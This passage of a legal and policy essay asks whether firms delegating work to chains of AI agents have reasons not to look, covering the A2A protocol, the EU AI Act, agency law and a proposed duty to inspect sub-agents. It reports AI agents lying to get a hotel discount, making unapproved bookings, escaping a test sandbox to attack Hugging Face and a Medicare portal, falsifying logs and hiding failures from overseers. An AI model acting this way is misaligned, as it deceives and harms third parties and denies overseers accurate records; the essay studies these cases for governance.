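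Whether the law encourages companies to look depends largely on what earns the reduction. The European Parliament's proposed safe harbour for companies that lacked information would have rewarded the supermarket for having none. A general compliance defence would reward it for having a programme, and Arlen opposes such a defence, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. The reduction under the staged remedy is harder to earn through paperwork alone. The supermarket must identify a farm, report the abuse before outsiders do and start paying, so a questionnaire that every packing house answers with "yes" would not qualify.

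A harder case is the supermarket that searches properly but fails to find that the pickers are going unpaid. If it owes the same fine as one that never looked, an honest search loses part of its value. If any search excuses it, supermarkets can again get by with a superficial map. Arlen and Kraakman's separate penalties suggest that it should escape the fine for ignorance but still contribute to the remedy. An authority applying this rule would have to examine what the inspector did at the farm, such as whether she spoke to the pickers without their employer present.

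## What can an orchestrator find out about the agents it uses?

A company that delegates work to another company's AI agent learns about that agent largely from what the two programs exchange, because it has no site to inspect, whereas a supermarket can send an inspector to a farm.

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a payment service. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and delegates parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents, which other vendors often run. The operator is the company or person who deploys the orchestrator and is legally responsible for it.

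### Booking a trip through three companies

Suppose an engineering firm in Munich uses an orchestrator to arrange business trips, which makes the firm the operator. An employee needs a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for two nights. The orchestrator passes the request to a travel vendor's sub-agent. The sub-agent books the flight itself and passes the hotel request to an agent that belongs to a third company, the booking vendor. In supply chain terms, the travel vendor is a direct supplier and the booking vendor an indirect one.

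The booking agent gets a room for €180 a night instead of €240 by falsely claiming that the employee works for a chemical company whose staff get a special rate. The hotel loses €120 over the two nights. Like the tomato buyer, the firm sees only a good price.

The three programs can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for agents built by different companies. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. A committee that included Google, Microsoft, AWS and Salesforce then brought it to version 1.0, according to Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*

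The orchestrator starts with the travel sub-agent's Agent Card, a file that the vendor publishes at a standard address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, version and description, the address for requests, the formats it accepts and the credentials it requires. It also lists skills, such as booking flights or changing a reservation. These are the vendor's own claims, and they can be brief. *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, an online guide, includes a sample card whose whole description of an invoice agent is that it "extracts, validates, and reconciles invoice data". A vendor can sign its card so that the orchestrator can detect a forgery, but the signature doesn't prove that the agent works as described.

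The orchestrator then authenticates itself with the credentials that the card specifies, and the travel vendor's server checks them. This establishes which company is calling and what it is allowed to do, but not how either agent behaves.

The orchestrator then sends a message with the dates, the destination and a limit of €200 a night for the hotel. The travel sub-agent opens a task with its own number. In version 1.0, a task can be submitted, working, or paused because the agent needs more input or authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the sub-agent needs to know whether a 6 a.m. flight is acceptable, the task can stay paused until somebody answers, even days later.

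When the agent finishes, the orchestrator receives the output, which Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* calls an artifact. Here it is an itinerary and a receipt. The state "completed" means the agent has finished, not that it acted properly.

ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it. If an orchestrator had delegated the booking through A2A, it could have received a valid reservation and the state "completed" despite the unapproved changes.

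### What the protocol hides

To book the hotel, the travel sub-agent becomes a client of the booking agent. It reads the booking agent's card, presents credentials, sends a message and waits for a receipt. This exchange has a separate task number, and the orchestrator takes no part in it. A2A does not require the travel sub-agent to disclose that it has delegated anything. The firm's task stays in the "working" state, as it would if the travel sub-agent were searching for rooms itself.

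Much else is hidden by design. The project's introductory page, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, describes agents that cooperate "without exposing their internal state, memory, or tools". A guide to version 1.0 from the Agentic AI Foundation also lists the underlying model and the agent's internal plan among the things a client never gets. The client doesn't see the vendor's standing instructions to its agent either. In the example, those instructions might tell the booking agent to find the lowest rate, and the agent's reasoning might include the step at which it chose a false employer. The booking vendor may have both the instructions and the reasoning, but neither the firm nor the travel vendor receives them through A2A.

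Vendors have good reasons for this secrecy. One is that a vendor's instructions and tools may be its main commercial advantage, and *A2A*, an online introduction to the protocol, lists protecting trade secrets as a purpose of opacity. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it let outside researchers study an attack by its own agents. It cited intellectual property and allowed them to quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

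Security is another reason. The travel sub-agent's memory may contain other customers' passport numbers, and a list of its tools could help an attacker find a weak one. Giving clients like the engineering firm access to all this would also give it to malicious clients.

Opacity also makes it easier for agents from different companies to work together. The orchestrator needs to understand the travel sub-agent's messages but not its programming, so the travel vendor can replace the underlying model without asking its customers to change anything. Lossless Group argues in its notes on the protocol that this makes collaboration between organisations manageable.

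These reasons justify hiding an agent's instructions and memory better than hiding a subcontractor's name. The travel vendor could name the booking vendor without exposing its code or its customers' data, but it might prefer not to, in case the firm goes directly to the booking vendor next time. A packing house may withhold its growers' names for the same reason.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents cooperate "without needing access" to each other's internals, but vendors are free to reveal more. Two companies can also agree on a protocol extension that carries additional information. Or the orchestrator could ask whether another company's agent booked the hotel, but it couldn't check the answer through A2A. The firm would then be in much the same position as a supermarket with a completed questionnaire.

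### Who knows about the false employer?

Some information about the booking does reach the firm. If the hotel's receipt names the chemical company whose rate applied, and the travel sub-agent forwards the receipt unchanged, anyone who knows where the employee works could see that something is wrong.

Whether anyone notices depends on where the information ends up. The orchestrating model has only its working context, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the messages so far and the results from its tools. An operator that keeps logs of what the orchestrator sent, received and did can have more information than the model. Each vendor has its own logs, which may also cover its agent's tools and reasoning.

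| Fact | Orchestrating model | Engineering firm's logs | Travel vendor | Booking vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room cost €180 a night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The receipt names a chemical company | Yes, while the receipt is in its context | If the firm stores outputs | Yes | Yes |
| A third company booked the room | Only if the travel sub-agent reports it | Only if the travel sub-agent reports it | Yes | Yes |
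| The booking agent entered a false employer | No | No | Only if it investigates | If it records its agent's actions |

"Yes" in the vendors' columns means only that the information is somewhere in their systems. The booking vendor may never have opened the log that contains the false employer, so it could truthfully tell the firm that none of its staff knew about the false entry.

### How the information disappears

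When a long task fills a model's limited working context, the system may replace earlier text with a summary. The orchestrator might reduce the receipt to "hotel booked, €180 a night, within budget". That summary is accurate and has all the orchestrator needs to finish the trip, but it omits the chemical company. If someone later asks the orchestrator whether anything about the booking looked unusual, its context will no longer contain the clue. The firm's logs may still contain the receipt, unless they store only the orchestrator's final report.

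METR's investigation offers some evidence of how AI-written summaries lose important facts. Its researchers used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse their material because there was so much of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another summarised an episode in which an agent had submitted a malicious change to another company's code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose records it was reading.

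That was a different job from shortening an orchestrator's context, and METR got somewhat better results by changing its instructions. The evidence also concerns a single model. But an operator that has one AI agent summarise another's work faces the same risk, because a summary can leave out the fact that would have prompted a closer look.

Logs can also be incomplete or false. Most of the records METR examined lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and they gave no times for individual actions. In about 7 percent of them, agents had falsified some entries. Every falsification METR found was a small test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a log is accurate just because a computer produced it.

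The most ordinary problem is that nobody reads the logs. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A record of 3 million tokens contains somewhat more than 2 million words, which would take a person about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days of work, or roughly $300 per record, although some of the credits went on experiments and repeated analyses.

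Booking a trip produces a far shorter record than these. A program could compare the employer on each receipt with the firm's own name at almost no cost, but somebody has to think of that check first. A firm that makes thousands of bookings a year will probably open the logs only when a trip goes wrong, so it probably wouldn't open them for the Lisbon trip, which went smoothly.

### Nine days to trace an attack

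Two incidents in 2026 make it possible to measure how long an operator took to find out what its agents had done. OpenAI both owned and operated the agents in each case, so the incidents show how long a company can take to learn about its own agents' actions, but not what a vendor can hide from its customers.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents in the tests escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

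The table draws on the technical report that OpenAI published in August, except for the entry for 13 July, which comes from METR.

| Date | Who found out | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents in a test were using an internal server as a message board | Automated alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Somebody had gained administrator control of that server | Outage and automated alert |
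| 13 July | Hugging Face | It had an intruder, whose access it cut off | Its own security response |
| 16–17 July | The public, then OpenAI | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Hugging Face's blog post |
| 19 July | OpenAI's incident responders | There was unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Automated alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its agents were probably behind the attack | Comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
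| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI's statement |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

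Nine days may understate the delay, because parts of OpenAI had relevant information much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the test but advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered.

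Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. When OpenAI "knew" depends on whether one counts the staff who saw the message board or only the leaders who could have understood its importance. The law often settles such questions by imputation.

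The agents also delegated work to each other, which made their activity harder to follow. METR examined 30 randomly chosen records and found that nine of the agents had received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. Someone reading one of those nine records would have seen an assignment but might have needed to read several other records to find out which agent had started it.

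OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, which the engineering firm could not get from its vendors. But its automated monitoring of such reasoning had focused on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on those in research tests. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was assessing its own tool after it knew what to look for.

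METR did not check that claim or examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to focus on the days around the attack. The account of who knew what inside OpenAI therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

### Twelve weeks to tell a government

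The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Documents that the government released in November give a more independent account of this case. The table draws on Information Age's report about those documents, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and on Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), published the day the incident became public.

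| Date | Who found out | How |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review of past tests and training runs |
| 11 September | Security staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | An email that OpenAI had sent the day before |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials | Notification within the government |
| 24 September | The public | An announcement by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

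OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover what its agent had done, then another 29 to tell the government. Only the first period shows how long it was unaware, because during the second it had the information and was still investigating. OpenAI has since said it wanted to give a detailed account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

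Even then, Services Australia took almost 36 hours to deal with OpenAI's email, because it went to an address for tips from the public that the agency checked once a day. The agency confirmed the security weakness on 15 September. Its own systems had not detected the access in June, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions all along, but it searched its logs only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of billions of test and training runs. Without that attack, the Medicare record might have stayed unread much longer. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the review would have found nothing.

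It is hard to predict from these cases how long the engineering firm would take to learn about the false employer. OpenAI was running tests and research without all the safeguards it applies to its commercial products, so a travel vendor might detect misconduct sooner. But OpenAI could read its agents' actions and reasoning directly, while the firm would have to rely on two vendors to search their records and share what they found.

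The hotel might be the first to notice, when the chemical company asks about a guest it has never employed. The hotel would complain to the booking vendor, whose agent made the reservation. The booking vendor knows its customer, the travel vendor, but may never have heard of the engineering firm. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened within a day of comparing evidence, but only two companies were involved and they were already talking to each other.

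## Does delegating to AI agents create the same reason not to look?

The engineering firm could catch the false employer on the hotel's receipt with a program that costs almost nothing. But once the firm knew, it would have to repay the hotel or knowingly keep a discount obtained by a lie. Like the supermarket, it has a reason to stay ignorant. Delegating to a machine may add another temptation, because the firm can ask for a result without saying how to get it.

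### Asking a machine for profit

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this temptation. In the simplest, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2 and so on up to six. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

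In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report them.

| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

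In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were roughly as honest with each method as the people in the first study, so being forced to delegate does not explain the cheating.

The 15 percent figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted everyone who chose anything but full accuracy as dishonest, including people who left it in the middle. But the main findings held when they compared the amounts reported instead.

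Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. A participant can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, as they would have to in writing the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6". In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares using the dial to telling someone to minimise your tax burden and looking the other way. An orchestrator's instruction to find the cheapest room allows similar deniability, although the firm that wrote it may never have imagined that an agent would lie.

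### Machines that agree to cheat

The dial controlled a simple program, not a language model. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human and one for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The study found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

The larger difference was in whether the recipients complied. When instructed to report all sixes, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98 percent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79 percent. About half of the human recipients refused, even though they could earn more by complying.

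The researchers then repeated the study with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, paying a 35 percent tax on it to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and humans to declare 85 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. The models complied with about 60 percent of requests to declare nothing, a smaller share than in the die task. Across both tasks, humans complied with only 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating.

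Warnings reduced the models' compliance but seldom eliminated it. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls or income, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most models. The engineering firm could add a ban such as "do not claim a false employer" to every request its orchestrator sends, but only for lies that somebody has foreseen. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not apply to the agents that firms use now.

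### Is a vague goal willful ignorance?

A participant who turns the dial to profit resembles the players in earlier experiments who declined free information about how their choice would affect a stranger, because both gain money without having to see themselves as dishonest. But nobody offered the participants with the dial any information to decline.

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave 788 people the same kind of dial and let about half of them preview what the program would report at each setting. Those participants tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 among the others, but requested just as much cheating. Changing the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" raised the share who chose full honesty from 11 to 30 percent and lowered the share who chose the most cheating from 31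 to 20 percent.

In this task, the excuse seems to have come more from the word "profit" than from uncertainty about what the program would do. If firms behave the same way, giving them more information about their agents will not be enough, because some will read it and carry on as before.

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found something closer to willful ignorance. Participants acted as loan officers deciding who would receive a real $10,000 loan, with help from an AI that predicted each borrower's risk of default. They could also ask why the AI had made each prediction. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, about 80 percent looked at the predictions but 45 percent looked at the explanations.

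Participants who earned more when borrowers repaid were more eager to see the predictions and more likely to avoid the explanations. In one condition, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when the explanations could not reveal that race or gender had affected the prediction. These participants wanted to use the AI's answer without learning anything that would make them uncomfortable using it, much as the firm might want the €180 room without reading the receipt.

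Moral evasion explained only some of the ignorance. In a second experiment, where fairness was not at stake, participants were willing to pay 25.6 percent less for an explanation after receiving other information that made the explanation more useful, because they did not see how the two fitted together. A firm might leave its agents' records unread for the same innocent reason.

Choosing an agent can have the same effect as giving it a vague goal. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed people how various agents had reported past die rolls and let them choose one. People preferred the dishonest agents and chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. A firm that compares travel vendors only by price could choose a dishonest agent unintentionally, because a booking agent that lies about employers will get lower rates.

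### From one machine to a chain of companies

Like the earlier experiments without AI, these don't show how often firms avoid knowledge. Each participant also dealt with a single agent, whereas the engineering firm's request passed through two other companies.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines whether cheating spreads between AI agents. Among agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated in 39 percent of cases, so the habit largely failed to pass between agents. This finding is mildly reassuring for chains in which agents exchange only short messages, but it concerns agents solving test problems, not companies buying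 services from each other.

A firm that does want to know what its agents did may still get a false answer. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents while interfering with their tools and environments, and found that all of them sometimes hid failures or claimed to have done things they had not. Asking a sub-agent whether anything went wrong is therefore a poor substitute for checking its work.

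### What the AI Act requires before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes both standing duties to look for problems and duties triggered by knowledge of them. The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that only uses the system is a deployer.

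| Provision | Who must act | What starts the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Provider | Nothing, it always applies | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life |
| Article 72 | Provider | Nothing, it always applies | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
| Article 26(5), monitoring | Deployer | Using the system | Monitor it according to the provider's instructions |
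| Article 26(5), suspension | Deployer | Reason to consider that proper use may present a risk | Tell the provider and the authority, and stop using it |
| Article 20 | Provider | Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it |
| Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident | Report it, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it |

"Reason to consider" is broader than actual knowledge, because a company can have a reason to consider something it has not considered. Under that standard alone, a provider could still benefit from receiving as little information as possible. The standing duties limit this benefit. A provider that never hears of a serious incident might not miss any reporting deadline, but it breaches Article 72 if it never heard because it collected no data.

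Article 72 also comes closest to a duty to inspect sub-agents, because it requires the provider's monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how its system interacts with other AI systems. The deployer has no equivalent duty. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so if those don't cover sub-agents, the deployer can argue that it did not have to examine them.

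None of these provisions would help the hotel in Lisbon, because booking business trips is not a high-risk use. Suppose instead that the firm recruits engineers with an orchestrator that sends applications to one vendor's sub-agent, which consults another vendor's. If the firm bought the orchestrator, it is a deployer and has only the duties in Article 26. If it built the orchestrator and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider and has all the duties in the table. A firm that bought a travel orchestrator and switched it to recruiting would also become a provider, because it had changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one.

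An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 26 therefore does not require the recruiting firm to monitor anything until December 2027.

### Does the firm know what its model has read?

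If a duty begins when a company knows something, it matters whose knowledge counts as the company's. American law generally imputes a human agent's knowledge to the principal. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, this covers facts that the agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. The section makes exceptions for agents who act against the principal's interests or who owe someone else a duty of secrecy.

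In *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, DeMott (2003) describes an art collector whose agent sells a painting as a Vermeer. The agent knows it is a forgery, but the collector does not. If the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the collector, the buyer can sue her for fraud. Even if it does not, the buyer can sue her for breach of warranty, because that claim does not depend on what anyone knew.

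DeMott, who was the Restatement's official reporter, justifies imputation partly by agents' incentives. An agent may keep quiet if he thinks his principal would prefer not to know. Under imputation, his silence does not protect her, so she gains less by employing people who keep bad news to themselves.

The rule does not extend easily to software. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a legal agent, does not agree to act under the principal's control. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that most of the scholarship relies on common law and leaves out civil law systems. Germany's Civil Code has its own rule on a representative's knowledge (section 166), but it also assumes a human representative.

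The vendors are companies, however, and companies can be agents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which makes hiring software, had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. Chang (2026) argues that this theory remains valid despite the withdrawal of federal guidance on AI in hiring, because it rests on the Restatement. If a court treated the travel vendor as the firm's agent, it might impute to the firm whatever the vendor's staff knew about the booking.

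Courts have occasionally had to decide whose knowledge matters when a program acts alone. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and expected, while the dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that a programmer's intention becomes a fiction as systems depart from what their developers had in mind. But the dissenting judge's test requires evidence of the circumstances in which a system acted, which companies that use AI agents do not reliably record.

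A court or legislature could draw the line in several places, and each would give the firm a different way to stay ignorant.

| What counts as the firm's knowledge | Does it know about the chemical company? | How it could avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Only what its staff have read | No | Leave the logs unopened |
| Everything its model has processed | Yes, if the receipt reached the orchestrator | Ask vendors to send less |
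| What a reasonable check of its records would reveal | Yes, if it stored the receipt | Keep fewer records |

If the law counted only what staff have read, firms could use automation to avoid legal responsibility. The law could impute a travel clerk's knowledge of a receipt to the firm, but if an orchestrator replaced the clerk, the firm would be treated as not knowing what the receipt said. Counting everything the model has processed would remove that advantage, but it would treat the firm as knowing millions of details that nobody has connected. It would also penalise a firm for requesting full receipts when a competitor accepts a one-line confirmation.

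The last option resembles the American product safety rule, under which a company is treated as knowing what it would have found by taking reasonable care. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure such knowledge. A company's score for a fact depends on how long its best available procedure takes to find the fact (T) relative to a reference time (R), and on how often the procedure is wrong (e).

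Score = (1 − e) ÷ (1 + T/R)

The firm counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the reference time is one hour and the error rate is 10 percent. If a program can check the firm's stored receipts in one minute, the score is 0.89, so the firm counts as knowing about the chemical company. If the firm has to ask both vendors to search their records, which takes 40 hours, the score is 0.02 and the firm doesn't count as knowing.

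Perrier lets the reference time and the threshold depend on context, and those two choices could decide most cases. The score also falls if the firm deletes its receipts, so the measure works only alongside a duty to keep records. Perrier suggests that refusing to run an easy query could support a finding of willful blindness. Under *Global-Tech*, a court would still need evidence that somebody at the firm believed a false booking was highly probable.

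Agency law also has a knowledge trigger. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that a principal who accepts the benefits of an agent's unauthorised act can become bound by it (ratification), but only if the principal knows the material facts. If the same rule applied to software, a firm that discovered the false employer and kept the discount might be bound by the lie, while one that never looked would not. The Restatement narrows this gap by allowing a court to find ratification if the principal knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate and accepted the benefit without doing so.

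### Who pays when a chain causes harm?

The hotel could try to avoid the question of knowledge by suing the firm for negligence. Suppose that 2 percent of bookings involve a false claim that costs a hotel €120, and that checking a booking costs the firm 10 cents. The check would prevent an average loss of €2.40, so a reasonable firm would run it. As with the uninspected chemical tank, a court could find the firm at fault for deciding not to look. But many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and few hotels would sue over €120.

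Other claims do require knowledge. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates sub-agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user's general instruction provides no evidence of specific knowledge or willful blindness, and the user may have had no practical ability to supervise the copying. The kind of vague instruction that made cheating easier in the experiments would therefore also help the user in court.

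Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how the system operated, including which goals it pursued, what it predicted and what safeguards it had. Courts would use this as evidence about the people who built and used the system, without treating the AI as a person. A firm that ran an orchestrator with no safeguards could then be at fault for that choice. But the approach depends on records, and in the Lisbon case the most important ones belong to the booking vendor.

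Supervision is also difficult because the firm can assess the itinerary but not the booking agent's conduct. A principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can assess the agent's performance, according to the Restatement comment quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and economics to analyse such problems. In an earlier version of the article, Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring and incentives will work for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. Liability can't deter software, as *AI Agents are not ready* observes, but it can still influence the companies that build and deploy it.

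Much of this remains untested. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) acknowledge that many of the problems they analyse had not yet appeared in real cases, and they expect most disputes to come from the most common uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that a recent legal statement left open how to attribute damage when several AI systems in a supply chain contribute to it.

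### Why a firm might look anyway

The best argument against a new duty is that firms already lose money when their agents fail. Suppose that 3 percent of bookings contain a wrong date or a room that does not exist, that each of these errors costs the firm €200 on average, and that a 50-cent check on every booking catches them all. The check saves the firm an average of €5.50 per booking after its own cost, so the firm will run it even if no law requires it.

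But the firm would not see the false employer as a failure, since the employee got a room for less money. Suppose the earlier figures for false claims apply, and the firm repays the hotel whenever it finds one. Suppose also that outsiders expose 1 percent of false claims, and that each exposure costs the firm €1,000 in lost reputation on top of the €120.

Looking: €0.10 + 0.02 × €120 = €2.50

Not looking: 0.02 × 0.01 × €1,120 = €0.22

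The firm therefore has a reason to check the dates but not the employer. An employee who opens the receipt to confirm the dates may also notice the chemical company's name, but a program that reads only the dates will not.

Even so, the firm has a weaker reason to stay ignorant than the supermarket did. Its remedy costs €120, compared with €500,000 for the supermarket, so looking becomes cheaper than not looking once an exposed lie would cost it more than about €12,400 in reputation. For the supermarket, the reputational loss over one farm would have had to exceed €5.5 million. After the publicity about OpenAI's agents in 2026, a company could easily expect a story about its AI lying to hotels to cost it more than €12,400. The comparison would change for a recruiting agent that illegally rejected older applicants, because compensating them could be expensive.

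Contracts can also encourage inspection. The firm could require the travel vendor to name its subcontractors, keep records and allow audits. EU data protection law already requires some of this. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that handles the employee's personal data on the firm's behalf must get the firm's written authorisation before passing the data to another processor, and must allow audits. The article does not apply in the same way if the vendor decides how to use the data, as a travel company often will.

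A vendor's promise to compensate the firm for any harm has a less certain effect, because it gives the vendor a reason to supervise its agents but gives the firm less reason to check them. A small customer may also have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Audit rights achieve little if nobody uses them carefully. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people asked too often to verify an agent's work may start approving it without real scrutiny. A firm that never uses its audit right may also look more at fault than a firm that never had one, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason not to ask for the right.

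## What should a duty to inspect sub-agents contain?

The engineering firm in Munich saves money by not looking for false claims in its hotel bookings, and existing law gives it few instructions for finding them. A duty to inspect sub-agents could change both. Researchers have already proposed much of what such a duty would need, but mostly as technical tools rather than legal obligations. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three of these tools (identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs) but does not recommend adopting them immediately.

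The duty in the table combines such proposals with inferences from the laws on supply chains, product safety and pollution described earlier.

| Part of the duty | What the engineering firm would do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List its sub-agents and say which may delegate further | Published proposals for identifiers and delegation limits; the standing duty to keep a list is an inference from risk mapping |
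| Trigger events | Investigate whenever a listed event occurs | Published proposals for automatic alerts; the customer's duty to follow them up is an inference from the German Act |
| Records | Keep logs and answer for what a reasonable search of them would reveal | Published proposals for logs; their legal effect is an inference from American product safety law |
| Random checks | Examine a sample of ordinary tasks without any suspicion | Mostly an inference from duties to map risks in advance |
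| Limits on closed agents | Give less authority to agents it cannot inspect | Published proposals for graduated authority; the legal requirement is an inference from border rules |
| Protection for reporting | Report problems without admitting fault | Published proposals for confidential reporting; the reduced penalty is an inference from environmental law |

### A list of agents and their subcontractors

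The firm cannot inspect the booking vendor's agent if it doesn't know the agent exists, and A2A allows the travel vendor's sub-agent to pass on work without disclosing it. The duty would therefore begin with an inventory of who runs each sub-agent, what it does, which data and payment methods it can use, and whether it may delegate further. The firm would have to keep this inventory even if no booking had ever gone wrong.

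To keep the list accurate, the firm needs a way to tell agents apart. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, linked to information such as its certificates and the person or company responsible for it. If an agent splits a task among sub-agents, the IDs could link each sub-agent's activities to the agent that created it. As with a car's licence plate, the responsible party's name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when somebody has a legal claim. With such an ID on the reservation, the Lisbon hotel could trace the false employer to the firm's task without waiting for two vendors to search their records.

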